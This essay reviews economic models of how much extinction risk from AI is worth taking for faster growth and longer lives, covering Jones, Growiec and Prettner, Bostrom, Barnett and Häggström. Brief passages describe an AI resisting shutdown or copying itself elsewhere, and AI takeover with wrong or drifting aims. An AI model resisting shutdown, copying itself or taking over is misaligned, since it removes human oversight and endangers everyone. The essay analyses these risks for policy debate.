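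Jones suggested to SIEPR that poorer countries may be more willing than the United States to accept AI risk. The formula can't be used to estimate how much more willing, because it breaks down at low incomes. With γ = 2, v(c) falls to zero at about $5,700 a year, implying that anyone poorer is no better off alive than dead. Many people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) estimated an average value of a statistical life of $107,000 in low-income countries, which is far below their $6.4 million for high-income countries but well above zero.

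Jones also suspects that the entrepreneurs who build AI tolerate more risk than the average person. If a founder has log utility and the public has γ = 2, they could agree to switch the AI on but disagree by 35 years about when to switch it off. But a founder's wealth should make them more cautious. Even with log utility, someone who consumes a thousand times the American average values a year of life at about 13 years' consumption, and should refuse a 1% annual risk in return for 10% growth. A founder who accepts it must expect to gain much more than 10% a year, want something other than consumption, or think the risk is lower.

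### How curved utility is

The most direct evidence comes from how people treat financial risks. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates of γ from 92 studies. The published estimates were too high on average because large ones were more likely to be published. After correcting for this, Elminejad and colleagues put the mean at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. They also found that economists who assume a value for γ choose higher values than the data support.

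In Jones's model, that range covers almost every policy. With g = 10% and δ = 1%, the best period of AI use is 40 years at γ = 1, with a one-in-three risk of extinction, and ten months at γ = 7. Most of the drop occurs just above γ = 1. The best period is 22 years at γ = 1.1 and eight years at γ = 1.5, where the risk of extinction is 8%. A finding that γ is "around 1" therefore doesn't establish that a one-in-three risk is acceptable.

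Hammitt (2026) argues in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that turning down a bet shows which option a person prefers, but not how much better off that option would make them, because many different scales of well-being fit the same choice. To infer well-being from choices, economists have to add an assumption, such as that people are neutral towards risks to their well-being itself. Some philosophers defend that assumption, but no observation of behaviour can confirm it. The objection is weaker if the planner asks only which gambles people would accept for themselves, since studies of risk measure that. It is much stronger if the planner adds up gains and losses across different people.

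Researchers can also estimate γ from the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life, which is the percentage by which that value rises when income rises by 1%. In Jones's formula, this elasticity equals γ + 1/v(c). When v(c) is 6, the elasticity is about 1.2 for log utility (γ = 1), 2.2 for γ = 2 and 3.2 for γ = 3. These predictions are far enough apart to test.

The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* is the largest recent test, combining 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries. The elasticities range from 0.5 to 1.5, and most are at 1 or slightly above. The companion chapter, *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, advises governments to assume an elasticity of 1 and to check their results with 0.5 in rich countries and 1.5 in poorer ones. Taken at face value, these numbers favour log utility over γ = 2.

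However, they come mostly from comparing countries, whereas Jones's model concerns one society that grows richer over time. Evidence from within single countries over time is thin and contradictory. Studies that the OECD reviews found elasticities of 1.5 to 2 for the United States between 1940 and 1980, 3 for China between 2005 and 2016, and about 0.8 for the Czech Republic over five years. In Taiwan the estimate was between 2 and 5, but it dropped below 1 when the researchers accounted for workers choosing how risky a job to take. The OECD's own estimate for changes within countries is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from −1.5 to 4.8.

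With an elasticity of exactly 1, v(c) would stay at 6 however rich people became, and the model would have no stopping point. The planner would never start using AI at δ = 2% and would never stop at δ = 1%. In the second case, the planner would want to continue even after 460 years, when the chance of survival would be down to 1%, because the survivors would be so rich that expected well-being kept rising. Few people would accept that policy, which is a good reason not to apply an elasticity measured at today's incomes to incomes many times higher. With an elasticity of 1.5, the planner stops after about ten years, at nearly three times today's consumption and a 10% risk of extinction.

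The same evidence weakens the claim about rich and poor countries. If the value of life rises in proportion to income, a year of life is worth about the same number of years' consumption everywhere, and people in poor countries have no special reason to accept more risk than people in rich ones for the same percentage growth. Within the United States, Viscusi and Masterman estimate that the income elasticity of the value of life is only 0.5 to 0.7. That would make richer Americans more willing than poorer ones to take the risk, the reverse of the pattern in the table above.

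### If people cannot switch it off

Everything so far assumes that people can switch the AI off, that the danger then ends, and that they keep the wealth it created. Jones acknowledges that how to shut AI down is an important issue but doesn't address it. Jones's 2025 slides use only the one-time risk, and quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's question of how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves.

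The AI in the model can do research well enough to multiply growth by five, so it might be able to resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Shutting it down would also be hard politically. On the planned shutdown date, the AI is still delivering 10% growth and, if anyone is alive to decide, it has not killed everyone. People who started out poorer or have less curved utility want to keep using it. Any company or government that keeps a copy can continue without permission. The off switch that Barnett and Scher propose would have to be in place before the AI was running.

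If society could never switch the AI off, a permanent 1% annual risk would have the same effect as adding one percentage point to the discount rate. With ρ = 1% and no other growth, never using AI is worth 6 ÷ 0.01 = 600. Using it forever is worth at most 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350 with γ = 2, and 550 with log utility. So even the log-utility planner, who would have accepted 40 years of AI and a one-in-three chance of extinction, refuses to start. At ρ = 2% that planner would barely accept. If the danger came all at once at launch, the g/δ rule would no longer apply, and the planner would need to know the largest one-time risk worth taking.

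Even a small chance that the shutdown fails can make the plan worse than never starting. Suppose society plans to switch AI off after 4.5 years, with γ = 2 and ρ = 1%, and a failed shutdown means that the AI runs forever at the same annual risk. The plan beats never starting only if the chance of failure is below about 3%. With log utility, the limit for the 40-year plan is about 40%, because the potential gains are much larger.

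### If the danger outlasts the AI

Jones distinguishes two sources of existential risk. One is an AI more powerful than its makers, and switching it off might remove that danger. The other is a person who uses AI to cause harm, for example by designing a virus deadlier than Ebola that causes no symptoms for three months. The virus's design still exists after the AI is switched off. The methods for building another AI also remain, and people who know that AI made everyone richer will be tempted to use them.

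Some annual risk would then remain after the shutdown. If that risk did not depend on how long the AI had run, the planner would still stop at v(c*) = g/δ, because the leftover risk would reduce the value of every stopping date by the same proportion. But it could easily change the decision about whether to start. At ρ = 1%, the 1.4% gain under γ = 2 disappears if the leftover risk is more than about 0.014% a year, or one in 7,000. With log utility, the limit is about 0.12% a year.

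### If the wealth disappears with it

Whether people keep the gains after switching AI off depends on what the AI was doing. The models in the Jones slides distinguish between AI that helps produce goods and AI that helps produce ideas. A better battery or a new drug remains useful after the system that invented it is switched off, if people can still make it. An AI that drives lorries, writes software and runs factories produces only while it is on. When it stops, people have to take over the work or go without, and some of them will have lost the skills.

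Suppose that only a share k of the growth comes from ideas that survive the shutdown. The stopping rule becomes v(c*) = k × g/δ. At 10% growth and a 1% risk, k must be above 0.6 for the AI to be worth starting at all, whatever the value of γ. (This leaves out whatever people enjoyed while the AI was running, as the static model always does.)

If k is one half, then with γ = 2 and ρ = 1% the 4.5-year plan is worth about 593, compared with 600 for never starting. A society that had started the plan should still switch the AI off after 4.5 years, because living on the smaller surviving gains is worth 620, while running the AI forever is worth about 345. Voters would have to accept an immediate 20% fall in consumption to remove the risk of a deadly catastrophe that had not yet happened.

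## The largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking

If nobody can switch AGI off after launch, the planner can only choose whether to launch it. Jones uses a second model for this case, in which launching carries a one-time extinction risk, p. If people survive, the AI never endangers them again, their consumption grows faster forever, and they may also live longer. The risk cutoff, p*, is the highest risk at which launching still raises expected welfare.

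### The cutoff rule

Let U stand for the total discounted well-being of everyone from now on. Launching brings U(with AI) if people survive and nothing if they don't, so the planner launches when

(1 − p) × U(with AI) > U(without AI)

The two sides are equal at

p* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

A society that launches AGI when the risk of extinction is exactly at the cutoff, p*, has no expected gain from doing so. The further the risk is below p*, the larger the expected gain.

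To calculate U, Jones needs the growth rate g, the discount rate ρ, the birth rate b and the yearly death rate from ordinary causes, m. Population growth, b − m, offsets part of the discounting, so the weight on each later year falls at the net rate ρ − b + m. With today's consumption set at 1 and γ above 1, welfare per person alive today is

U = ū / (ρ − b + m) − [1 / (γ − 1)] × 1 / (ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g)

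The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone already lived at the ceiling on utility, ū. The second term is the shortfall from that ceiling, and faster growth makes it smaller.

Jones sets ρ − b at 1%. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. When γ is 2, the ceiling is 7, so

Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325

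With AI and 10% growth: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

p* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%

Jones repeats the calculation for other values of γ, for an AI that also halves mortality, and for a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite at once:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
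| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The first row uses γ = 1.01 because the formula only works for γ above 1. With log utility (γ = 1), the cutoff for 10% growth is almost the same, at 36%.

The γ = 2 cutoff changes only moderately with the other assumptions about money. The cutoff would be 3.2% if AI raised growth to 5% instead of 10%, and 3.4% if a year of life were worth nine years' consumption instead of six.

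### Why infinite wealth adds so little

With γ = 2, an average American already has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7. Infinite consumption would add the missing seventh. If incomes would otherwise stand still, the planner would therefore accept a risk of up to one in seven, or 14%. But incomes would not stand still. Ordinary growth of 2% a year closes part of the same gap, a little later and without the danger, and this halves the cutoff to one in fourteen. Jones's formula for this case shows the two steps separately:

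p* = 1 / [1 + (γ − 1) × v(c)] × 1 / [1 + (γ − 1) × g / (ρ − b + m)]

With v(c) = 6 and ordinary growth of 2%, this is 1/7 × 1/2 = 7.1%.

Jones told SIEPR that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity". That is roughly right if γ is 2 or 3. With γ = 2, welfare can rise from 325 to at most 350, and 10% growth provides two-thirds of that increase. But the claim is quite wrong near log utility, where the cutoff jumps from 35% with 10% growth to 93% with a singularity. At γ = 1.01, utility still has a ceiling, but it is 106, compared with utility of 6 today.

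If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling. Infinite consumption then has infinite value, and so does a one-in-a-million chance of it. The planner would therefore accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes γ is above 1. This result is a good reason to distrust log utility at extreme levels of wealth, but it does little to settle whether γ is nearer to 1.2 or 2 at the incomes people might reach in the next few decades.

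### What longer lives are worth

Longer lives add whole years of utility, so they aren't subject to the diminishing returns that apply to consumption. If AI halves mortality to 0.5% a year, life expectancy doubles to 200 years. With γ = 2, welfare after a successful launch rises to 458, and the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the extra years, since the cutoff would still be 26% if AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%.

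For example, a person who faces a 1% yearly chance of death and discounts later years at 1% a year can expect the equivalent of 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 undiscounted years. Halving mortality raises this to 1/(0.005 + 0.01) ≈ 67. A three-in-four chance of 67 years is worth as much as 50 years for certain, so the break-even risk is 25% before counting any extra income. Without discounting, the choice would be between 100 years for certain and a chance of 200, and the break-even risk would be 50%.

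Jones writes in slides from October 2025, "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than everyone dying separately would want lower cutoffs.

Jones assumes the halving of mortality rather than deriving it. The only argument for it is that an AI able to raise growth to 10% could probably also cure cancer and heart disease. But smaller cuts in mortality would also raise the cutoff. With γ = 2, each tenth by which AI cuts mortality adds about five percentage points, so a cut of just one tenth doubles the cutoff to 9.7%. Even if mortality stayed at 1% for 20 years after the launch and then halved, the cutoff would still be 23%.

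A better objection is that the cures may not require AGI. In the slides *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones mentions focusing on narrow AI, for example in medical research, as one possible way to reduce the danger. Suppose narrow AI could safely halve mortality while growth stayed at 2%. Welfare without AGI would then be 438 instead of 325, and launching AGI for faster growth would be worth an extinction risk of only 4.3%. So the high cutoffs depend on AGI delivering medical progress that safer tools can't.

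Jones's 2024 article differs somewhat from the 2023 working paper behind these figures. The working paper uses one rate to discount both a person's own later years and the lives of later generations. The revised model has a separate rate for each, according to Houlden's April 2024 summary of Jones. Jones's slides about the published article give a cutoff of 33% for log utility and "2% or less" for γ = 2 or 3. If AI halves mortality, a planner with γ = 3 still accepts a risk of about 25%. The main change is therefore at γ = 2, where the cutoff from growth alone fell from 4.9% to "2% or less". A planner who gives more weight to later generations would be expected to accept less risk, since ordinary growth would make those generations rich anyway.

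### A much stricter calculation

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that a planner with γ above 1 would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. (By transformative AI they mean AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. "P(doom)" is the popular name for someone's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.)

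Growiec and Prettner argue that the largest benefits of AI would come only with an AI takeover. In their view, slow human judgement holds back the rest of the economy as long as people make the important decisions. Growth could rise towards 20–30% a year, the historical pace at which computing power has accumulated, only if machines made those decisions too, and people would then have no way to intervene.

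An AI takeover can end in doom in two ways. The AI may have the wrong aims from the start, or it may start with good aims and cause disaster later by failing to correct them as circumstances change. Neither requires the AI to be hostile. It might take energy that people need and use it for an unrelated project. Its makers might define human welfare so narrowly that they leave out something essential, such as fresh water, or so widely that they include something lethal. Side effects of rapid growth might build up unnoticed for decades. The AI might also stop working once people depend on it completely.

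The probability of doom combines four guesses: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that its aims are wrong, and that, if they are right, it fails to keep them right. If each is 50%, the total is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 19%

In that case, the chance of a takeover that goes well is only 6%. Another of their illustrations has a similar p(doom), 15%, but a 65% chance of a takeover that goes well. Two people can therefore give nearly the same p(doom) but have very different reasons to launch.

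In their central case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and growth is 30% a year after a takeover and 1.75% without one. The planner then accepts:

- an immediate risk of extinction of at most 0.28%
- certain extinction, if it comes no sooner than 196 years after the takeover
- a 1.2% chance of an AI that fails after 50 years, on top of an immediate risk of 0.003%
- a yearly risk that rises with consumption, if it levels off below about 0.009%

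If the yearly risk instead keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner refuses altogether.

These limits are far below Jones's, even though γ = 1.5 should make the planner accept more risk than γ = 2. The main reason is that they imply a much higher value for a year of life. Jones sets that value at six years' consumption, to match the risks people accept at work. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a minimum subsistence level, and their cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For an average American, that would put subsistence at around a dollar a year. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, or about $17 million, roughly seventy times Jones's figure.

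Keeping their growth and discount rates, but setting the value of a year of life back to 6, gives very different cutoffs:

| γ | Year of life, in years of consumption (Growiec and Prettner) | Highest immediate risk (Growiec and Prettner) | Highest immediate risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

The same change lowers the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction from 196 years to 63. So the requirement for near-perfect safety comes mostly from an implausibly high value of life, and much less from γ being above 1. A planner with γ = 1.5 and ordinary American attitudes to risk would accept a one-in-six risk of extinction in exchange for 30% growth.

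Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption people should give up to remove the risk. Even with log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In an economy growing at 30% a year, this only sets consumption back by about seven years, but a society could hardly give up that much before the growth arrived.

Their calculations leave out the benefit of longer lives. They consider only whether AI might lower the risk of extinction from other causes, such as pandemics or nuclear war, and reply that it could just as well raise that risk, which is in any case tiny compared with the danger from AI. But ordinary deaths, at about 1% of people a year, leave AI far more mortality to reduce than asteroids and supervolcanoes do, and the chance to reduce them accounts for most of the risk that Jones's planner accepts.

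A takeover is also less attractive if people can benefit from AI while keeping control. Growiec and Prettner expect AI without a takeover to raise growth somewhat and to carry no extinction risk. If it raised growth to 5%, handing over control to reach 30% growth would justify an extinction risk of up to 3.2% in Jones's model with γ = 2, compared with 6.3% if the alternative were today's 2% growth.

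### What experts expect

Jones's 2025 paper, which has the same title as the slides, cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets (Grace and colleagues, published in 2024). The median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, and the average was above 10%. The survey is now at least two years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

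More recently, in March 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, including about three percentage points from AI, according to Growiec and Prettner. This may be too low, since forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. Superforecasters put the risk from AI at 0.38%, but they also underestimated recent AI progress by more than other groups did.

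Well-known individuals disagree far more. Growiec and Prettner list estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). Elon Musk has said 10–20%, Dario Amodei 10–25%, Yoshua Bengio 20%, Geoffrey Hinton 50% and Daniel Kokotajlo 70%.

A planner with γ = 2 who cares only about the faster growth has a cutoff of 4.9%. This planner would launch on the estimates of LeCun, the superforecasters or the Metaculus users, be almost exactly undecided at the survey's lower median, and refuse on all the others. If AI would also halve mortality, the cutoff would be 29%, and the planner would launch on every estimate up to Bengio's, refusing only on those of Hinton, Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky. Someone who puts the risk at 10–25% and wants to build AGI anyway therefore can't justify it by economic growth alone, unless they have nearly log utility. Otherwise, they need to count the medical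 benefits or believe that refusing would not prevent the danger.

Estimates that include loss of control overstate the chance that everyone dies. However, most estimates also allow for the possibility that dangerous AI never arrives, which lowers them, whereas p is the risk once someone launches it. If the survey's 5% includes a 50% chance that nobody builds such AI, the risk given a launch is 10%. Growiec and Prettner illustrate the superforecasters' 0.38% as a 2% chance that AI takes over multiplied by a 19% chance that a takeover ends in doom. The 2% and 19% are their own guesses, but they show how someone can quote a very low p(doom) and still have good reason to oppose a launch.

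### Now, never and more than once

Jones's planner can only launch now or never. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares launching to a dangerous operation that could give a patient many more healthy years. The patient also has to decide when to have it, because a more skilful surgeon may become available later. So if the risk is below p*, launching now is better than never launching, but waiting may be better still. A risk above p* doesn't justify a permanent ban if the risk could still come down.

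Jones accepts this point. He writes that it may be best to delay until further work no longer makes AI safer, and that the cutoffs apply from then on. Safety improvements are especially valuable when the risk is close to the cutoff. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, launching at a 4% risk raises expected welfare from 325 to 328. Lowering the risk to 3% would add another 3.4, which is more than the gain from launching at 4%.

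Companies also keep building new systems, so society may face this decision many times. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) asks what would happen if society applied such cutoffs at several turning points. The total risk depends on whether society recalculates the cutoff each time. Suppose γ is 2, one launch raises growth to 10%, and a second immediately brings infinite consumption. The first justifies a risk of 4.9%. The second justifies only 2.4%, because welfare is already 341.7 instead of 325. The two risks combine to 7.1%, the same as the cutoff for a single jump to infinite consumption. If society instead accepted a 4.9% risk for each of ten new systems, the total risk would be 39%.

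### Changing the utility function

Philip Trammell, an economist whose argument Houlden reports, doubts that the ceiling on utility stays fixed. New medicines, foods and electronics let a rich person live better today than an infinitely rich person could have lived a thousand years ago, and AI might invent things that money can't yet buy. If a launch immediately raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, and raised the value of every year with it, the γ = 2 cutoff for 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 17%. But ordinary research also invents new products, so the planner should count only what AI adds beyond that.

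In Jones's formula, the death rate matters only through its effect on population growth, b − m (the birth rate minus the death rate). Raising the birth rate by half a percentage point, with nobody living longer, would therefore raise the γ = 2 cutoff to 29%, the same as halving mortality. Readers who value longer lives but see no benefit in a larger population can instead count only people alive today, and the cutoff is still 29% if those people discount their own future at 1% a year.

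harsimony argues that an AI able to double lifespans would probably change birth rates too, and tries a case in which it raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk rises from 30% in the original model to 52%. With fast enough population growth, the formula would recommend accepting a risk above 100%, which is meaningless. To prevent this, harsimony gives each additional person less weight as the population grows. The cutoff is then 36% if welfare depends on the logarithm of population, and 8% under a more sharply curved formula.

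The 36% figure counts the deaths of everyone alive at launch as no loss, because harsimony sets today's population to 1 for convenience and the logarithm of 1 is zero. With a population of 8 billion, a discount rate of 3%, γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the same method gives about 10%.

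## People alive today and people not yet born

Jones's planner counts future people but gives later years less weight. Someone who gives future people full weight will see extinction as the loss of far more than eight billion lives. Delay will matter more to someone who counts only people alive today, because many of them will die before AGI arrives.

### Two arguments from welfare

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gave the best-known argument for putting safety ahead of speed:

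1. A good life is worth the same whenever someone lives it, whether or not that person exists yet.
2. If humanity survives, it could settle other stars and last for billions of years. At ten billion people per star, the Virgo Supercluster, which contains our own galaxy, could hold 10²³ people at a time.
3. A delay in reaching that future loses only the years of the delay, while extinction loses all of it.
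4. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The last step works because 10 million years is 1% of a billion years. Bostrom's figures give little reason for haste, even though each second of delay loses more than ten trillion possible lives. Nobody can realistically change the date by more than a few decades, which is a tiny fraction of billions of years.

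The argument depends heavily on not discounting. At ρ = 1%, a good year a thousand years from now counts for about 1/22,000 as much as one today. At the same rate, in the earlier example where yearly well-being is 6 without AGI and 8 after a successful launch, cutting the one-time risk from 10% to 9% justifies a delay of about six and a half years.

The opposing argument starts from the person-affecting view, which holds that extinction is bad because it kills people, not because it prevents others from being born.

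1. Only effects on people who exist now, or who will exist whatever society chooses, count.
2. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year.
3. A successful AGI could prevent most of these deaths and give people much longer lives.
4. Each year of delay therefore costs about 0.75% of living people that chance.
5. A year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points or more.

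Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) explores this view, beginning with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 years for certain, so launching raises life expectancy unless the risk of extinction is above 97%. If AI added only 20 years, that threshold would be 33%. Both calculations give the thousandth year of a life the same value as the coming year. Bostrom's later models drop that assumption and give more cautious results.

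### Barnett's case for speed

Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, wants AI to arrive sooner for the sake of people alive today. (A different Barnett co-wrote the off-switch proposal.) Longtermists, who think effects on the far future matter most, often cite *Astronomical Waste*. Barnett replies that experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years, so nobody can claim to know what an AI policy will do over billions of years.

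Barnett also thinks Bostrom's argument suits asteroids better than AI. A large enough asteroid would leave a dead planet, but an AI that killed everyone could go on to build a civilisation and settle the stars. If that civilisation's members were conscious, their lives might matter as much as ours. In Barnett's view, the lives at stake in an AI takeover are therefore those of the eight billion people alive now, and an AI powerful enough to kill them could also cure ageing.

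Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because "nearly a billion people" would die in the meantime. At 170,000 deaths a day, the total is closer to 620 million. The conclusion still follows if only people alive today count, since cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would prevent about 80 million expected deaths among them.

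Readers of Barnett's essay raised several objections. Toby Tremlett pointed out that AI might cause human extinction before it could keep running without people, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The power stations would then fail and the AI would stop too, so Bostrom's original argument would apply in full.

Another reader, Denkenberger, argued that Barnett's argument works only if a future run by AI is worth almost exactly as much as one run by people, because with so many possible lives at stake, even a minute difference in value would outweigh any effect on people alive today. Barnett answered that people may eventually lose control anyway, so preventing a takeover now might prolong human control only briefly. Denkenberger replied that even if the eventual loss of control were 99.9999999% likely, the stakes would still be astronomical because of the remaining chance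 of keeping it.

On Bostrom's assumptions, Denkenberger is right about the size of the stakes, but someone also has to judge which future would be better. Barnett sees no reason why minds in computers should matter less than biological ones. Dylan Richardson, another reader, thinks AI minds could be far stranger than ours, perhaps with only fleeting experiences or mostly painful ones. If nobody can tell which future would be better, large numbers alone don't favour either side. The uncertainty is still some reason to wait, because people who control the future can hand it over later but probably can't take it back.

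Charlie Guthmann accused Barnett of being clueless about the harms while treating the benefits as guaranteed. New drugs take at least seven years to win approval, so AGI in 2030 might not change medicine much before the early 2040s. This lag lowers the risk worth taking, because people would face the danger immediately and get the cures later. But it doesn't make delaying AGI much less harmful, because if the cures come ten years after the launch, postponing the launch by a year still postpones the cures by a year.

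Guthmann's complaint about one-sided doubt is strong, because predicting extinction within a decade doesn't require predicting the next billion years. Anyone confident enough to predict AI's medical benefits in the 2030s also has to consider its dangers in that decade.

Barnett also rejects the idea that medical AI could supply the cures without the danger. Medicine depends on the whole economy. For example, spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which needed large-scale helium plants, among other things. Barnett therefore expects more from AI agents that can do many jobs, and thinks the same abilities make them both useful and dangerous.

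### When caring more about the future favours a launch

One might expect a planner who gives more weight to the future to accept less risk of extinction. Jones found that this depends on whether AI lengthens life. These are the cutoffs for an AI that brings infinite consumption, with γ = 2:

| Discount rate minus birth rate, ρ − b | AI leaves mortality at 1% | AI halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1% | 30% |
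| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91% |

In the first column, AI only makes people rich sooner. Ordinary growth would eventually bring them close to the ceiling on utility anyway, so AI gives them only a temporary gain, at the risk of permanent extinction. The more the planner cares about later centuries, the less this temporary gain matters compared with that risk, so the cutoff approaches zero as the net discount rate does.

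The second column shows the opposite pattern because longer lives are a permanent gain. With the lower discount rate, the net rate ρ − b + m is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. A constant stream of well-being is worth eleven times as much at 0.05% as at 0.55%. A one-in-eleven chance of the better future is therefore enough to break even, which accounts for nearly all of the 91%.

However, longer lives count in this formula only because they make the population grow faster forever. To show that his result doesn't depend on this, he gives a simpler example. Suppose N people are born each year, each lives for L years, and there is no discounting. Expected welfare in a typical year is

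W = (1 − p) × N × L × u(c)

With 100 million births a year and lives of 100 years, ten billion people are alive at any time. Doubling the lifespan raises that to twenty billion. An even chance of twenty billion is worth the same as ten billion for certain, so the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%.

The example confirms the direction of Jones's result but not its size. Without endless population growth, doubling the lifespan justifies a risk of 50%, not 91%. Even the 50% assumes that the number of births stays the same. If people who lived twice as long had half as many children, ten billion would still be alive at any time, W would not change, and the planner would accept no risk. Such a planner values longer lives only because they add to the number of people alive, which is not why most people who want a cure for cancer want one.

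Jones's result is also consistent with *Astronomical Waste*. Both give great weight to the future, but Jones compares launching with never launching, while Bostrom compares it with launching later. Suppose humanity would last a million years in the example with ten and twenty billion people. The planner would accept a 49% risk of extinction if the only alternative were never to have longer lives. But if the risk were 10% and waiting could lower it to 9%, the same planner would wait up to about 24,000 years.

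### A tenth of humanity, or a one-in-ten chance of losing everyone

Both the person-affecting calculation and Jones's planner treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. The equivalence is easy to understand if only the living count, but more surprising in Jones's model, which includes future generations. It holds there because total welfare is proportional to today's population and birth and death rates never change, so a society that loses a tenth of its people remains permanently a tenth smaller than it would have been.

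Real populations can recover. If humanity were a tenth smaller for 50 years and then returned to its old path, the loss would be about 6% of the future's value at Jones's net discount rate of 2%, compared with 10% for the gamble on extinction. A lower discount rate widens the gap, and without discounting the temporary loss is almost negligible compared with the permanent one. So once the model allows for recovery, Jones's planner should fear a risk of extinction more than a disaster that humanity survives with the same number of expected deaths.

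Extinction and partial catastrophe also differ in ways that don't depend on counting future people. A partial catastrophe would leave survivors to grieve, which makes it worse for the living in that respect. But extinction would end things many people care about, such as their children's lives, their work, their language or their country.

A critic in an online discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper argued that if a 97% risk of extinction is worth taking for 1,400-year lives, then so is killing 97% of people at random to give the rest 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous, and the first is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about what comes after. Bostrom replied that 97% is the risk at which life expectancy breaks even, not a risk he calls acceptable. He added that choosing people to kill may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, and that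 some people object to such unequal outcomes. These replies are reasonable, but they imply that expected lifespan leaves out a lot of what matters in the decision.

Surveys of public opinion on extinction give mixed results. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States for *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Respondents thought humanity should prevent its own extinction, but did not see it as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left just enough people to recover. They were more likely to see extinction as uniquely bad when asked about an animal species.

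In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 66–70% of people in small American and Chinese samples thought extinction within a century would be bad. Another 21–27% called it neither good nor bad. The reasons respondents endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress and a failure of duty to future generations, neither of which concerns the number of deaths, and the pain of those who died.

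When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But another group, asked to rank eight issues, put extinction sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People who put healthcare first may find the argument based on 170,000 deaths a day more persuasive than the one based on 10²³ future lives. Neither survey asked whether people would risk extinction to get better healthcare, and the models depend on that trade-off.

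### The dispute over counting only the living

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, which surprised readers who knew him for *Astronomical Waste*. But *Astronomical Waste* already had a section on that view, where he wrote that people who hold it should give more emphasis to speed and balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. The 2026 paper quantifies that tradeoff and leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later.

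In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström sees that limit as a way to avoid responsibility. If anyone objects that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can say that they merely follow from an assumption. Häggström thinks researchers must answer for what they choose to publish first, especially when policymakers may take it literally and there may not be time for the follow-up.

Häggström also objects that the calculation misrepresents even what people alive today want. Many of them care about future generations, and Häggström guesses that most would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Both figures are far below 97%, though each is one person's judgement and not a survey result.

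The case against haste doesn't depend on counting future generations, however. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) called bringing them into the argument an impractical detour, since AI might kill everyone now alive by 2030. Even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today. Häggström and Bostrom both take the interests of living people seriously, but they disagree about what those interests are and who may put them at risk.

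Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't ask for unanimity, because giving everyone a veto would stop almost any large project. People who would die during a delay haven't consented to waiting, either. But consent normally matters more when exposing people to a new danger than when failing to rescue them from old age.

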